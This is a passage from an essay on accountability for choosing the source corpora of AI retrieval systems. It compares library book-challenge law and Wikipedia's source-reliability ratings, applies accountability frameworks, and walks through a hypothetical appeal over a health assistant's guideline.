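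Under Senate Bill 13, a 2025 Texas law, Fort Worth's school district gave lay people more of the work. It set up an advisory council of community members, who had to judge lists of hundreds of books a month. Albanese (2026) reported in *The Queue* that the council fell behind and delayed purchases, and that the district abolished it in November 2026. Librarians now send their recommendations straight to the elected board, which can refuse any of them. They must still list proposed purchases 30 days in advance.

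The two sides disagree less than the court cases suggest, since the American Library Association also wants the board to approve the policy and hear the final appeal. It opposes a board or administrator removing a book without following that policy. Boards have a strong claim to decide what a collection is for and which criteria apply, and a much weaker one to reject individual books from a list that nobody on the board has read. But a required procedure doesn't stop a board from writing a one-sided policy and following it.

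### What this would mean for a public body's AI system

These cases are about books, so applying them to AI systems restricted to chosen sources is an inference. Suppose a Texas county's health department runs an assistant that answers only from documents the department selects, and it leaves out a report that criticises one of its programmes. A resident probably could not claim a right in court to receive that report, because ten judges have rejected such a right for library books.

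If courts also adopted the seven judges' view of government speech, the report's author would probably lose too. The argument looks stronger for an assistant than for a library, because the assistant writes new sentences under the department's name and the public would take them as the department's own, whereas nobody thinks a library wrote its novels. Florida's argument would let the department fill the whole corpus with documents from one side. The experiment by Yang, Dong and colleagues suggests that the answers would then lean the same way, even if every document were accurate.

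Several things would limit this. EveryLibrary's *Rejecting Government Speech Doctrine in Public Libraries in Little v. Llano County* points out that the Fifth Circuit left open whether other parts of the Constitution restrict removals. A legislature could require public bodies to publish their criteria or hear complaints. A school's assistant might count as part of the curriculum, and the Eighth Circuit's standard would then require an educational reason for leaving a document out.

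The doctrine doesn't apply to the British government's GOV.UK Chat or the Icelandic service, which are outside American law. Private curators such as OpenEvidence don't need it, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. The Supreme Court has also treated a private company's selection of other people's speech as expression the amendment can protect.

How a public body builds its corpus could also matter. If a city chose every document itself, it would resemble the city that chose its monuments. It would be closer to Boston with its flagpole if it invited any local group to add documents, and it might then have to accept some it disliked.

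## How Wikipedia's editors rate sources and dispute the ratings

Volunteer editors decide which sources Wikipedia may cite, in discussions that anyone can read. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the website, says it stays out of these discussions. On the English edition, editors have rated hundreds of newspapers, websites and organisations. Readers mostly trust the results without checking the sources. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 0.3 percent of the people who visit a page click on a citation.

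### How a source gets its rating

Editors must support what they write with reliable published sources. Under a guideline they adopted in 2005, a source is reliable mainly if it has a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. An editor who doubts a source can raise it on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum with searchable archives. Others reply with evidence of the source's errors, corrections or standing among experts.

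If a dispute is important or keeps recurring, an editor can open a request for comment, which puts a question to the whole community, often for several weeks. An experienced editor who took no part in the discussion then closes it and writes a statement of what the community agreed. The closer is supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count votes. As a reminder of this, editors call their contributions "!votes", using the programming symbol for "not".

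Since 2018 editors have summarised the outcomes in the perennial sources list, so called because arguments about the same sources kept returning. Wikipedia's own page *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* explains the five categories:

| Category | What editors may do with the source |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite it on subjects within its expertise |
| No consensus | Decide case by case |
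| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person |
| Deprecated | Almost never cite it, except for uncontroversial statements about itself |
| Blacklisted | Link to it only if someone has approved that particular link |

Wikipedia's software treats deprecated and blacklisted sources differently. When an unregistered visitor or an account less than seven days old cites a deprecated source, a bot usually removes the link. Other editors usually see a warning, which they can dismiss, according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page. Only blacklisting works like the enforced block-list in CoCounsel's web search. Its main purpose is to stop spam and other abuse, so a blacklisted site may still be accurate.

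Whether editors can cite a source depends on the claim as well as the source's rating. A newspaper that is reliable on politics may be a poor source on philosophy, its opinion columns count only as their authors' opinions, and medical claims need stronger sources than most newspapers. Even a deprecated newspaper can be cited for its own editorial position. A source that is missing from the list may be excellent or terrible, since editors may never have argued about it.

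A source usually needs two significant discussions or one request for comment to get on the list. A discussion can count as significant with only two participants, so the number of people behind a rating ranges from a handful to more than a hundred. Once a closer has ruled on a request for comment, normally only a newer request can overturn the result.

Most of Wikipedia's citations fall outside the list's main categories. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compares Wikipedia with Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, counted 880 web domains on the list. Generally reliable sources received 12.7 percent of Wikipedia's citations, generally unreliable ones 2.9 percent and blacklisted ones 0.04 percent. The other five-sixths or so went to sources in the remaining two categories or, presumably in most cases, to unlisted sources. Whoever is editing an article still decides whether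 an unlisted source is reliable enough to cite.

Editors don't defer to professional raters either. They rate Ad Fontes Media, which scores articles for reliability and bias, as generally unreliable because they consider it self-published and question its methods.

### The *Daily Mail* and the argument from better sources

In February 2017 editors made the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, the first source they deprecated. The closing statement cited the paper's "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Opponents had argued that the paper was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past.

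According to BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source*, the closing statement's answer to the first objection was that if the Daily Mail is reliable on a subject, better sources should exist for it too. The guidance on deprecated sources now goes further, advising editors that they may reasonably assume a claim is false if no better source contains it. The second objection partly survived, as editors still note that older issues may be more dependable.

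The argument about better sources concerns what Wikipedia loses by not using the paper, not whether any given article is true. It works well for an event that ten newspapers covered, but badly for an exclusive interview or for a small closed corpus that may not contain the better source.

Editors have kept arguing about how strictly to apply deprecation. In a December 2021 discussion on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (*Archive 365*), an editor called Nishidani complained that some colleagues treated deprecation as "holy writ", which forced others to keep defending good scholarly sources. BilledMammal replied that the rule was working as intended, because information worth including would have appeared in a reliable source too.

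*The Times* suggested in an editorial that the editors disliked the *Daily Mail*'s opinions more than its errors. Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, replied in effect that the *Mail* ran stories that weren't true. Editors upheld the decision in 2019. They usually borrow the wording of the 2017 statement when they propose to deprecate another source.

### Fox News and the difference between bias and error

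In 2010 editors decided that Fox News was biased but generally reliable, and they have argued about it ever since. In July 2020 a panel of administrators, editors elected by the community to enforce its rules, ended the "generally reliable" rating for politics and science but kept it for other subjects, according to WIRED's *Why Wikipedia Decided to Stop Calling Fox a 'Reliable' Source*.

Another request for comment, about the Fox News website and not the television shows, opened on 30 July 2022. The options were upgrade, no change, downgrade or deprecate. The discussion is archived on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (*Archive 385*).

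The editor JPxG argued that Fox's choice of stories was irrelevant, because if Fox ignored something bad that Donald Trump had done, other outlets would report it and editors would cite them instead. JPxG thought only repeated false statements should count against a source. Andrevan, who had proposed the downgrade, accepted that test and claimed that Fox failed it, citing failed fact checks and misinformation about COVID-19. Others replied that many of the examples came from headlines, which editors already treat as unreliable, and that Fox publishes corrections. Dumuzid conceded that Fox still did plenty of factual reporting but didn't think volunteers should have to "separate good Fox from bad Fox".

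JPxG's argument holds for one outlet but not for a whole list, which can become unbalanced even if each exclusion is fair. The perennial sources list has no rating for its overall balance, because each discussion concerns one source.

The closer, KevinL, found in September 2022 that editors agreed Fox was not generally reliable on these subjects but had not agreed to call it generally unreliable. Fox therefore kept its middle rating, which had marked a lack of agreement in 2020 but now reflected this limited agreement. KevinL gave less weight to complaints about the talk shows, since most outlets keep opinion separate from news, but counted the headlines because they affect an outlet's reputation for accuracy. KevinL also acknowledged that the guideline gives "very limited guidance" on how reliable a source has to be. Editors could therefore agree on all of Fox's errors and still choose different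 ratings. By June 2024, editors had lowered Fox to generally unreliable on politics and science.

A losing editor can at least see from such a statement which arguments counted and why. Most curators of AI systems publish nothing comparable.

### One website with three dated ratings

Editors rate CNET, an American technology website, separately for three periods. They consider its articles generally reliable up to October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought the site. They reached no consensus on the following two years. They consider articles from November 2022 onward generally unreliable, because CNET had begun publishing AI-generated articles full of factual errors.

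This solves the problem of the invented boiler journal, whose honest old reviews would have been rated lower because of its dishonest new ones, but it doesn't remove the delay. Editors downgraded CNET in February 2023, about three months after the worst period began and more than two years after the sale. An editor who checked the list in between would have found the old rating.

The affair also made editors suspicious of other websites that Red Ventures owned, such as Bankrate, and in 2024 they discussed all of them together. Having the same owner is a good reason to check these sites, but only weak evidence that they are unreliable.

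The publisher Ziff Davis bought CNET from Red Ventures on 1 October 2024, according to EncycloReader, a site that republishes encyclopedia articles. A sale doesn't change a rating by itself. If the new owner has raised standards, somebody has to open a new discussion and show that they have improved.

### The Anti-Defamation League and ratings by subject

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American Jewish organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism. In early 2024 it had a single entry on the list, as a generally reliable source, with a note that some editors considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. From April to June, about 120 editors argued over whether that rating was still right. Some considered the ADL reliable in every context, and others in none.

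As of June 2025, Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/1* listed three ratings for the ADL. Editors rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including antisemitism connected with the conflict. On antisemitism that didn't involve Israel or Zionism, they decided case by case. They still rated it generally reliable on other subjects, such as American hate groups. They trusted its database of hate symbols to establish that a symbol exists, but not to explain the symbol's history.

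The ADL condemned the decision as part of a "campaign to delegitimize" it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations joined the criticism. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, warned that American Jews worried about rising antisemitism would face a real problem if journalists also began to ignore the ADL's data. Stephen Harrison, who writes about Wikipedia for *Slate*, responded to the headlines by saying that the ADL had not been banned and that editors could still cite it on other subjects. But he thought the editors could explain better why they sometimes distrust advocacy groups.

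The editors complained that the ADL had published false statements about the conflict without retracting them, and that it counted some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents under a definition of antisemitism that critics consider too broad. The first complaint is about accuracy, but checking facts can't settle the second, because people who agree about what happened at a protest may still disagree about whether to call it antisemitic. The rating is therefore partly a judgement about viewpoint, and would be easier to defend if the editors had rated the two complaints separately.

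### What happens to a source after a bad rating

Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues measured how long citations to a source lasted in the year before editors deprecated or blacklisted it and in the year after. The median fell from 146 days to 45, and the 75th percentile fell from 248 days to 176. The researchers left the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* out of the main analysis because editors had discussed their status so many times.

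Editors deprecate a source when they have lost patience with it, so they might have removed many of these citations anyway. A comparison in the same study makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. The share of articles citing at least one of the sources that are now deprecated or blacklisted fell from 0.95 percent before 2018 to 0.17 percent by March 2022. Over the same period, the share citing a site on an outside list of 791 false or misleading news sites stayed at 0.65 percent. If editors had simply become more careful about bad sources in general, both shares should have fallen.

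On the most-viewed pages, however, the proportion of bad citations began to fall in 2016, before the list existed. The list probably sped up work that experienced editors were already doing on the pages they watched, and extended it to other pages.

New editors also learn the ratings from experienced ones. In a random sample of pages, newcomers who had once edited an article on the same day as an experienced editor later added fewer bad sources than similar newcomers who hadn't.

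### Why editors became stricter

Wikipedia's rules on sources were much looser in its early years, and *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023) describes how they changed. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson compared the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism across successive years. Steinsson sorted each version into one of five classes, from treating a fringe view as normal to debunking it outright. Many articles moved towards debunking, and none moved the other way. The article on homeopathy, for example, once presented the views of homeopathy's advocates and critics, but by 2020 its first line described homeopathy as pseudoscientific.

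The written rule still required a neutral point of view and hardly changed, but editors came to read it differently. Steinsson traces the shift to early disputes, including rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006, in which Wikipedia's elected arbitrators mostly disciplined editors who wanted more room for fringe views. Some of the losers broke the rules and were banned, some left, and some adapted. With fewer opponents, the winners won the next dispute more easily. They also had more experience with the rules, and could take turns undoing an opponent's edits so that none of them broke the limits on repeated changes.

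In Steinsson's account, this explains why editors deprecated the *Daily Mail* in 2017 and not earlier. They had debated such sources for nearly a decade, but enough editors had opposed a ban to prevent consensus. Many of those opponents had left by 2017. Over the next four years, editors deprecated 38 more sources.

Steinsson argues that Donald Trump's election and the alarm about fake news came too late to explain a change that had been under way for years, and that the *Daily Mail* is an old newspaper, not a fake news site. New editors probably didn't cause the change either, because those who edit against the established reading of the rules tend to give in or leave.

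The weak point of Steinsson's study is how it sorts editors. It puts those more supportive of "conspiracy theories, pseudoscience, and conservatism" in one losing camp, so a conservative who trusted the *Daily Mail* on British politics could be grouped with someone who believed in homeopathy. The study gives good evidence that the losing editors left, but not that all of them were wrong. On homeopathy or the climate, the articles moved towards what scientists had found, so those editors' departure made Wikipedia more accurate. On American politics there is often no comparable finding to check against, and the same process could have driven out honest dissent.

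### Whether the ratings follow politics

Distinguishing between the two possibilities requires comparing editors' ratings of outlets that are equally accurate but differ in politics. If editors rated the conservative outlets lower, that would be evidence of political bias. The closest study, *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022), examines which outlets editors cite, not how they rate them. It reports a "moderate yet systematic" liberal lean in the news outlets that the English edition cites. According to *Recent research* (2023) in The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write about their own project, the lean remained after the researchers accounted for each outlet's factual reporting score from Media Bias/Fact Check. The Signpost also pointed out that measuring a lean first requires deciding what neutral would look like.

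The accuracy scores are also a problem. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) reports that an index based on Media Bias/Fact Check matches the perennial sources list only loosely. Suppose Media Bias/Fact Check gives a careful newspaper and a careless one the same score, and editors prefer the careful one. If the careless papers with that score lean mostly to the right, the editors will seem to prefer the left even though they care only about accuracy. If the scores favour one side, adjusting for them could instead hide some of the editors' bias.

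The study supports the claim that Wikipedia's news citations lean moderately left, but it can't establish why. A lopsided outcome proves neither bias, as the research on Community Notes suggested, nor fairness.

### Critics and defenders

The ratings of American outlets look lopsided against conservative ones. Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026) lists the *Daily Caller*, *The Epoch Times* and *The Federalist* among the sources marked red. In *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, the writer Ashley Rindsberg found only two conservative American outlets with a green rating, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Weekly Standard*. Rindsberg contrasts this with the middle rating given to the Chinese state media *China Daily* and Xinhua. The Media Research Center, a conservative American group, called the list a blacklist in 2025.

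The list of deprecated sources gives these critics some support and weakens the comparison with China. In May 2024 it contained about 50 entries. At least ten were outlets on the American right, including Breitbart News and Newsmax, while only a few were on the American left, such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. But editors deprecated Breitbart and Occupy Democrats on the same day in 2018. They have also deprecated China's *Global Times* and its state broadcaster's international channel, as well as Russia's RT and Iran's Press TV. They rate right-leaning British newspapers such as *The Daily Telegraph* generally reliable. These ratings don't fit a simple rule against conservatives or in favour of hostile governments, but they don't settle whether editors judge American conservatives too harshly.

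Other critics object to the way editors decide. Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales and drafted its neutrality rule, wants to abolish decisions by consensus. He argues in Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses* that consensus is an "institutional fiction" that hides legitimate dissent. *Templates and sovereignty*, an academic study of five language editions, gives his complaint some support. It concludes that fairly small groups wrote many of the most important rules and claimed that the community agreed.

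The perennial sources list also began with one editor, MrX, and the community never formally adopted it, according to a passage by Rindsberg that the blog Why Evolution Is True quoted in 2024. Its origin mostly doesn't matter, because the list only summarises discussions, and anyone can read the discussion behind an entry and correct a bad summary. But the list itself now influences later disputes. Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide warns editors that challenging a source on the list is much less likely to change the consensus than challenging one that has been discussed only once.

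Most of the editors use pseudonyms, so nobody can be sure who they are. Critics see this as a lack of accountability. Pseudonyms also protect people who make unpopular decisions, and the American Library Association advises libraries to keep their reviewers' names private for the same reason.

American officials have started to put pressure on Wikipedia. In April 2025 Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, questioned the Wikimedia Foundation's tax-exempt status. In August two Republicans in the House of Representatives, James Comer and Nancy Mace, asked the foundation for records that would help identify editors whom Wikipedia's arbitrators had disciplined. Wilmot (2026) writes in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* that the Trump administration has joined a number of authoritarian governments in attacking the site. A member of Congress can fairly ask whether a tax-exempt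 charity is neutral, but volunteers who expect to be identified may avoid rating a politician's favourite outlet, whatever they think of its accuracy.

According to The Week's *Wikipedia*, Harrison thinks many of the attackers argue in bad faith and want to "subordinate" reality to their politics. Omer Benjakob of the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* wrote in 2020 that the list was more transparent than anything social media companies had done about disinformation. The editors Wilmot interviewed didn't see themselves as very political and felt loyal mainly to Wikipedia's policies and methods.

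Those methods apply to the founders as well. In November 2025 Wales said that the article "Gaza genocide" did not meet Wikipedia's neutrality standards and proposed a different opening. One editor told him to "show your homework" and said he was "just an editor". Wales had to argue for the change like anyone else. A company that curates a corpus for its own AI system has no such check on its founder.

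### Other languages

The ratings apply only to the English edition. Few other editions keep a similar list, and editions with the same core rules can reach very different results. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media. Steinsson mentions that the Croatian edition has lent credence to false history and to hostility towards gay people.

Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and Redi (2023) examined more than five million articles for *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*. They found that sources English-language editors considered untrustworthy continued to appear in other editions, especially sources aimed at smaller communities. When the English version of a page cited a poor source, versions in other languages tended to keep it too. In 2022 a European Union team that monitors disinformation found that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish,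 Portuguese and Vietnamese editions were citing pro-Russian websites that the English edition had blacklisted.

Some of these differences between editions are reasonable. A local newspaper may be the only source on a small country's politics, and English-speaking editors may be unable to read it. But many smaller editions also have too few volunteers to check their sources. They could at least check a source that another edition has blacklisted.

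A large edition can also fall behind. In November 2026, French editors and the technology news site Next found more than 30,000 references to websites that Next had identified as largely AI-generated, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). The references led to 2,187 sites, more than a tenth of those in Next's database. Some of the cited claims may be true, but readers have little reason to expect accuracy from a site that produces articles automatically.

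Wikimédia France, an association that supports the French edition, is working with Next to remove the references and block new ones. In December, volunteers are cleaning up references to 31 of the sites, one a day. The English edition's procedure would be too slow for this many sites. Its editors deprecated about seven sources a year between 2017 and May 2024, and at that rate they would need about three centuries to deprecate 2,187 one by one.

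## Holding the people who choose the sources to account

Wikipedia's editors debate sources in public, and a library lets people object to a book on a form and replies in writing. An AI system's curator makes similar decisions but may offer neither public debate nor a written reply. A feedback button lets users complain, but it doesn't require anyone to answer.

### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, where the forum might be a parliament, a court or an auditor. For a librarian who selects books, the forum is usually the library's governing board.

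Some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise, in Bovens's view, the actor is only handing out information. It doesn't have to be a penalty. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone but still get bad decisions put right, and having to explain a failure on television is a consequence too.

Bovens separates accountability from transparency, responsiveness and control, which people often confuse with it. A hospital's curator might publish a full list of the documents that its AI assistant may search. This makes the corpus transparent, and a forum would need the list, but nobody has to examine it and the curator never has to defend it. The curator might also ask the doctors every spring which documents they want added, which is responsive but happens before the decision, whereas accountability comes afterwards. A manager who orders the curator to delete a document controls the corpus, but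 neither of them has explained a decision.

Much of what operators of AI systems offer is transparency. The official record of GOV.UK Chat gives the British government's reasons for leaving out certain pages, but a member of the public can't use the record to make an official defend those reasons. Ministers do have to answer to Parliament, but this helps only if a member of Parliament takes an interest in what the assistant is allowed to search.

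### A fair procedure when people disagree

A forum needs a standard for judging the curator, and people who disagree about sources often disagree about the standard too. Health services have the same difficulty when they decide which treatments to pay for. The philosopher Norman Daniels reports in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2000) that some countries set up national commissions to write principles for rationing, but that the principles proved too general and unclear in practice. People still disagreed, for example, over how much priority to give the worst off. Daniels argued that they might nevertheless agree on a fair way of deciding.

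Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for such a procedure:

- **Publicity:** decision makers publish the grounds for their decisions.
- **Relevance:** they rely on reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant.
- **Revisability:** they can change a decision in response to new evidence and arguments.
- **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that they meet the other three conditions.

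The relevance condition requires reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant, even if they disagree with the decision. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes such people as seeking terms they can justify to each other. If a curator leaves out a clinical trial because it had only twelve patients, a critic may think the trial important but still accept that its size is relevant. No fair-minded critic would think it relevant that the trial's sponsor had stopped buying advertisements.

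Experts can fall short of this condition without acting in bad faith. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* examines a programme to manage waiting times in Ontario. Most of its expert panels used similar, justifiable reasons, but nobody stated them explicitly or applied them consistently. The public took no part in the decisions, so nobody could know whether patients would have chosen the same reasons.

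The evidence on enforcement is less clear. An Israeli committee that assesses treatments for public funding is not required by statute to publish its decisions or reasons, yet it has kept stable public support, according to *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees*. The study attributes this mainly to the committee's professional focus and transparency. A body can therefore earn trust by being open voluntarily, but people who rely on that openness have little protection if it stops.

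Some philosophers object that a procedure can meet all four conditions and still produce unfair decisions. When values conflict, the decision makers have to rely on their intuitions, which may reflect custom or vested interests. A panel choosing sources could likewise publish only relevant reasons and still give too much weight to the ones it liked. The four conditions don't prevent this, but they give the losing side a specific judgement to appeal against.

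Choosing sources is more like rationing than it may seem, because the model usually receives only three to five passages. A curator can easily admit two rival documents, but they still compete for those few places.

### How libraries and Wikipedia compare

Libraries and Wikipedia each meet some of these conditions. The library column below follows the American Library Association's advice, which a library may choose not to adopt.

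| | Library | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Whoever the library's policy allows, often only residents | Any editor |
| Standard | The library's own selection criteria, applied to the whole work | Mainly a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy |
| Status during review | The book stays on the shelf | The existing rating stands |
| Who decides | The director or board, after a committee's recommendation | Editors discuss, and an uninvolved editor judges what they agreed |
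| What is public | The policy; the complainant gets a written reply | The whole discussion and the closing statement |
| Appeal | To the governing board | Usually a new request for comment |
| Repeat challenges | Barred for a period set in the policy | Possible, though old arguments carry little weight |
| Consequences for the decider | The board can overrule staff, and voters can replace an elected board | Other editors can reverse the decision, and arbitrators can discipline rule-breakers |

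Libraries are better than Wikipedia at making someone answer for a decision. The nurse who objected to the fasting guide gets an acknowledgement, a timetable and a personal reply, and doesn't need to know how library committees work. A newcomer to Wikipedia's noticeboard may have to argue with people who know the rules far better, and no particular editor has to reply. A library also has a board above the person who chose the book, whereas Wikipedia's editors both make the decisions and judge them.

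Wikipedia does better at publishing reasons. An editor who loses a dispute can read every argument and see which ones persuaded the person who closed the discussion, while the nurse may never learn who sat on the committee. Editors can also rate a source differently by subject, as they did with the Anti-Defamation League, or by date, as they did with CNET, whereas a library committee usually has to keep, move or remove the whole book.

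Neither procedure works well when the people judging the dispute are at fault. A reader may have to appeal to the same library board that wanted a book removed, and on Wikipedia the editors who won the early disputes over fringe views faced less opposition afterwards. An AI system's curator should therefore send appeals to people who had no part in the original choice and don't work for the curator.

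### What is different about an AI system

Someone who wants a particular book can check whether a library's catalogue includes it, but a user reading an AI system's fluent, accurately referenced answer can't tell that a relevant source is missing. A published list of sources helps only people who already know what to look for. It would help more if the curator also listed the documents it had considered and rejected, with a reason for each. However, rejected publishers would then lobby the curator, and some might threaten to sue.

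Even a complete list of sources doesn't show which documents the system uses. If the model receives only the five top-ranked passages, a curator could satisfy a critic by adding a report that always ranks sixth and so never reaches the model. The list should therefore include how often each document reached the model, and people should be able to object to a document's ranking as well as its presence.

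An AI system can also spread a mistake much further than a library. A library that lends its one copy of the fasting guide for two weeks at a time reaches at most 26 borrowers a year. If an assistant answers two million questions a month and uses the guide for one in a thousand, the same bad advice could reach 2,000 people a month. That makes it hard to justify accepting complaints only from residents or customers, since anyone who reports the error can help protect all the users. But if one question in 10,000 led to a complaint, the curator would receive 200 a month, far too many for a committee that reads everything in full.

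Bovens describes a further difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders can't tell who in an organisation caused a decision. A bad medical answer may involve the people who wrote the guideline, the curator who admitted it, the engineer who ranked it and the company that trained the model. A forum could assign responsibility to the organisation as a whole, to its head, to all its members, or to each person in proportion to what they did. When an outsider complains, it makes most sense to assign responsibility to the organisation that operates the system, because a patient can't be expected to know whether a document is missing because of the curator or the ranking code, and the operator can find out.

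A private operator may owe its users no hearing. Bovens counts obligations that an organisation takes on voluntarily, such as inviting an audit, but a company can usually abandon those when they become inconvenient. One could argue that this is acceptable because publishers have always chosen what to print without giving readers a hearing, and dissatisfied customers can leave. That argument is reasonable for a subscriber who can easily compare two research tools, but much weaker for a patient who has to use whatever assistant the hospital bought, or for a user who can't see what the answers leave out.

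Users would still need a hearing even if accuracy improved. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) distinguishes a safe system from a legitimate one. A system might classify every benefit claim correctly under a rule that claimants have no meaningful way to challenge. A corpus of accurate documents can raise the same problem if its users disagree with the curator about which interests it should cover.

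### One objection from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a regional health service offers patients an assistant that answers only from 1,400 documents. A company runs it under contract. A patients' group objects to a 2019 guideline on long-lasting fatigue after a viral infection because it tells patients to exercise more each week even if they feel worse.

The group finds the guideline in the assistant's published source list. The entry gives the guideline's version and publisher, the date the company added it, the job title of the person who chose it, and the reason: "national specialist society; systematic review of trials". It also shows that passages from the exercise chapter reached the model for 3,100 of last month's 400,000 questions, so the group can tell that the chapter matters.

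There are three grounds for the objection. First, two trials since 2019 found that some patients got worse, and a 2024 guideline from another medical body, missing from the corpus, advises patients to stop when symptoms increase. Second, two of the disputed guideline's nine authors own clinics that sell exercise programmes. Third, no patient helped to write it.

The company publishes a dated record of what happens next:

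| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Objection received; decision due within six weeks |
| 4 March | Exercise chapter suspended because of possible serious harm |
| 20 March | Evidence received from the patients' group and the specialist society |
| 10 April | Panel decides, 5 votes to 2, and publishes its reasons |
| 17 April | Corpus changed and affected questions run again |
| 8 May | Specialist society appeals |
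| 5 June | Appeal rejected; no new challenge for a year without new evidence |

A doctor who had no part in choosing the guideline decides whether to suspend it. The company suspends a document only when an objection describes a plausible risk of serious harm, whereas Florida schools must suspend a book whenever someone objects to its sexual content. While a source is under review, the software adds a fixed notice saying so to answers about exercise. A warning given only to the model might have little effect, since models have often repeated claims from sources labelled unreliable.

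The panel has seven members: three clinicians, a specialist in medical evidence and three lay people. In a study of committees that deal with new medical technologies, Daniels noticed that a lone lay member on one committee was less effective than three lay members on another. The company publishes the panel's qualifications and financial interests but not their names.

The panel accepts the first ground. It treats the authors' clinics as a reason to check the evidence more carefully, which it has done, but not as proof that the advice is wrong. The lack of patients among the authors is harder to judge, because it raises the question of how much harm to a few people should count against a modest benefit to many. The panel says in its reasons that this is a judgement about values, so that nobody mistakes it for a medical finding.

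Five members vote to remove the exercise chapter, keep the chapter on diagnosis and add the 2024 guideline. The other two think the new trials are too small. They would keep both guidelines and have the assistant explain the disagreement. The majority replies that the search might pass only one guideline to the model. The published decision includes both views.

The company then checks whether the change has altered the answers, which requires a log of the passages the model received for each question. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) describe a system they designed that keeps such a log. It records who approved each version of a document and which version an AI system used. They also tested whether repeating a question returns the same documents, using 50 questions and 1,060 artificially generated documents. Keyword search returned identical sets every time, but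 a common form of vector search, which finds close matches quickly by approximation, returned different sets for 80 percent of the questions.

The overlap between two sets is the number of documents in both divided by the number in either, and it averaged 0.61. Two sets of five documents that share four have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. One run before a change and one run after it could therefore differ by chance.

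The company picks 200 of the 3,100 questions at random and asks each one five times with the old corpus and five times with the new one. The disputed advice appears at least once for 164 questions with the old corpus and for 22 with the new one. Using the log, the company traces the advice in 17 of those 22 to a hospital leaflet that had copied the 2019 guideline. In the other five, no retrieved passage supported the advice, so it probably came from the model's training. The company removes the leaflet's exercise section and blocks unsupported advice on the subject. The correction has also reduced coverage, as the assistant now declines to answer 19 of the 200 questions, up from 4.

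The specialist society appeals to the health service's independent complaints board because the panel has removed its work. The board rejects the appeal but orders the company to link to the society's response. If the company had missed the deadline or ignored the decision, the health service could have withheld part of its fee. Without that possible penalty, the arrangement would be a complaints process but not accountability in Bovens's sense.

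The procedure takes a lot of staff time. If each panel member spends three days on the case, the panel spends 21 working days on a single chapter. A hundred such cases a year would need nearly ten full-time people. The company would have to fix broken links and plain errors without a panel, combine complaints about the same document and save full reviews for serious disputes. Rerunning old questions also means storing what patients asked about their health. The company could reduce the privacy risk by deleting names and keeping the questions only briefly, or by writing its own test questions, which would represent real users less well.

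### Other ways to share the decision

Users could choose the sources themselves, as they do in Gemini Notebook, though Einarsson and colleagues point out that few mainstream systems let people restrict a search to particular sites or kinds of source. Choosing sources suits a student with a reading list, but a patient who has just received a diagnosis probably doesn't know which guidelines exist. Someone who distrusts doctors could pick only sources that share their views. The operator could also blame the user for every bad answer.

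Independent labels would show readers an outside rater's opinion of the documents without removing any, so neither the operator nor anyone else would get a veto. But the rater then has to define trustworthiness, and several raters can share a bias that goes unnoticed because they agree. A technical standard called Content Credentials can show where content came from, which helps against forgeries but doesn't establish whether a genuine document is right. Einarsson and colleagues also propose that a second AI model check every cited page against written criteria while the system answers. That would cover far more answers than human reviewers could, but it adds computing costs to every question, and somebody still has to write the criteria.

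Outside auditors can examine what users can't see, including rejected documents and ranking weights. *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (2022) applies Bovens's definition of accountability to such audits. Developers and operators would explain a system in a system card, and audits would let a forum investigate it. But Bovens notes that public auditors usually can't enforce their recommendations and depend on a parliament to put pressure on those responsible. An audit also goes out of date whenever engineers change the search, as the Icelandic researchers found when a small software change coincided with very different citations.

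A company might refuse an audit to keep its collection secret. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) describes a method, VeriRAG, that partly gets around this. The company commits to a fixed collection and then proves mathematically that its search returned the right documents from it, without revealing the rest. For a 37-gigabyte collection, producing the proof took 96 seconds and checking it took three. The method would expose a company that tampered with its search results, but not one that left good documents out of the collection.

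Liu and colleagues propose replacing the single curator with a committee of experts who score each document before the system may use it. A method called Shamir secret sharing keeps the experts' votes secret while letting anyone check the total.

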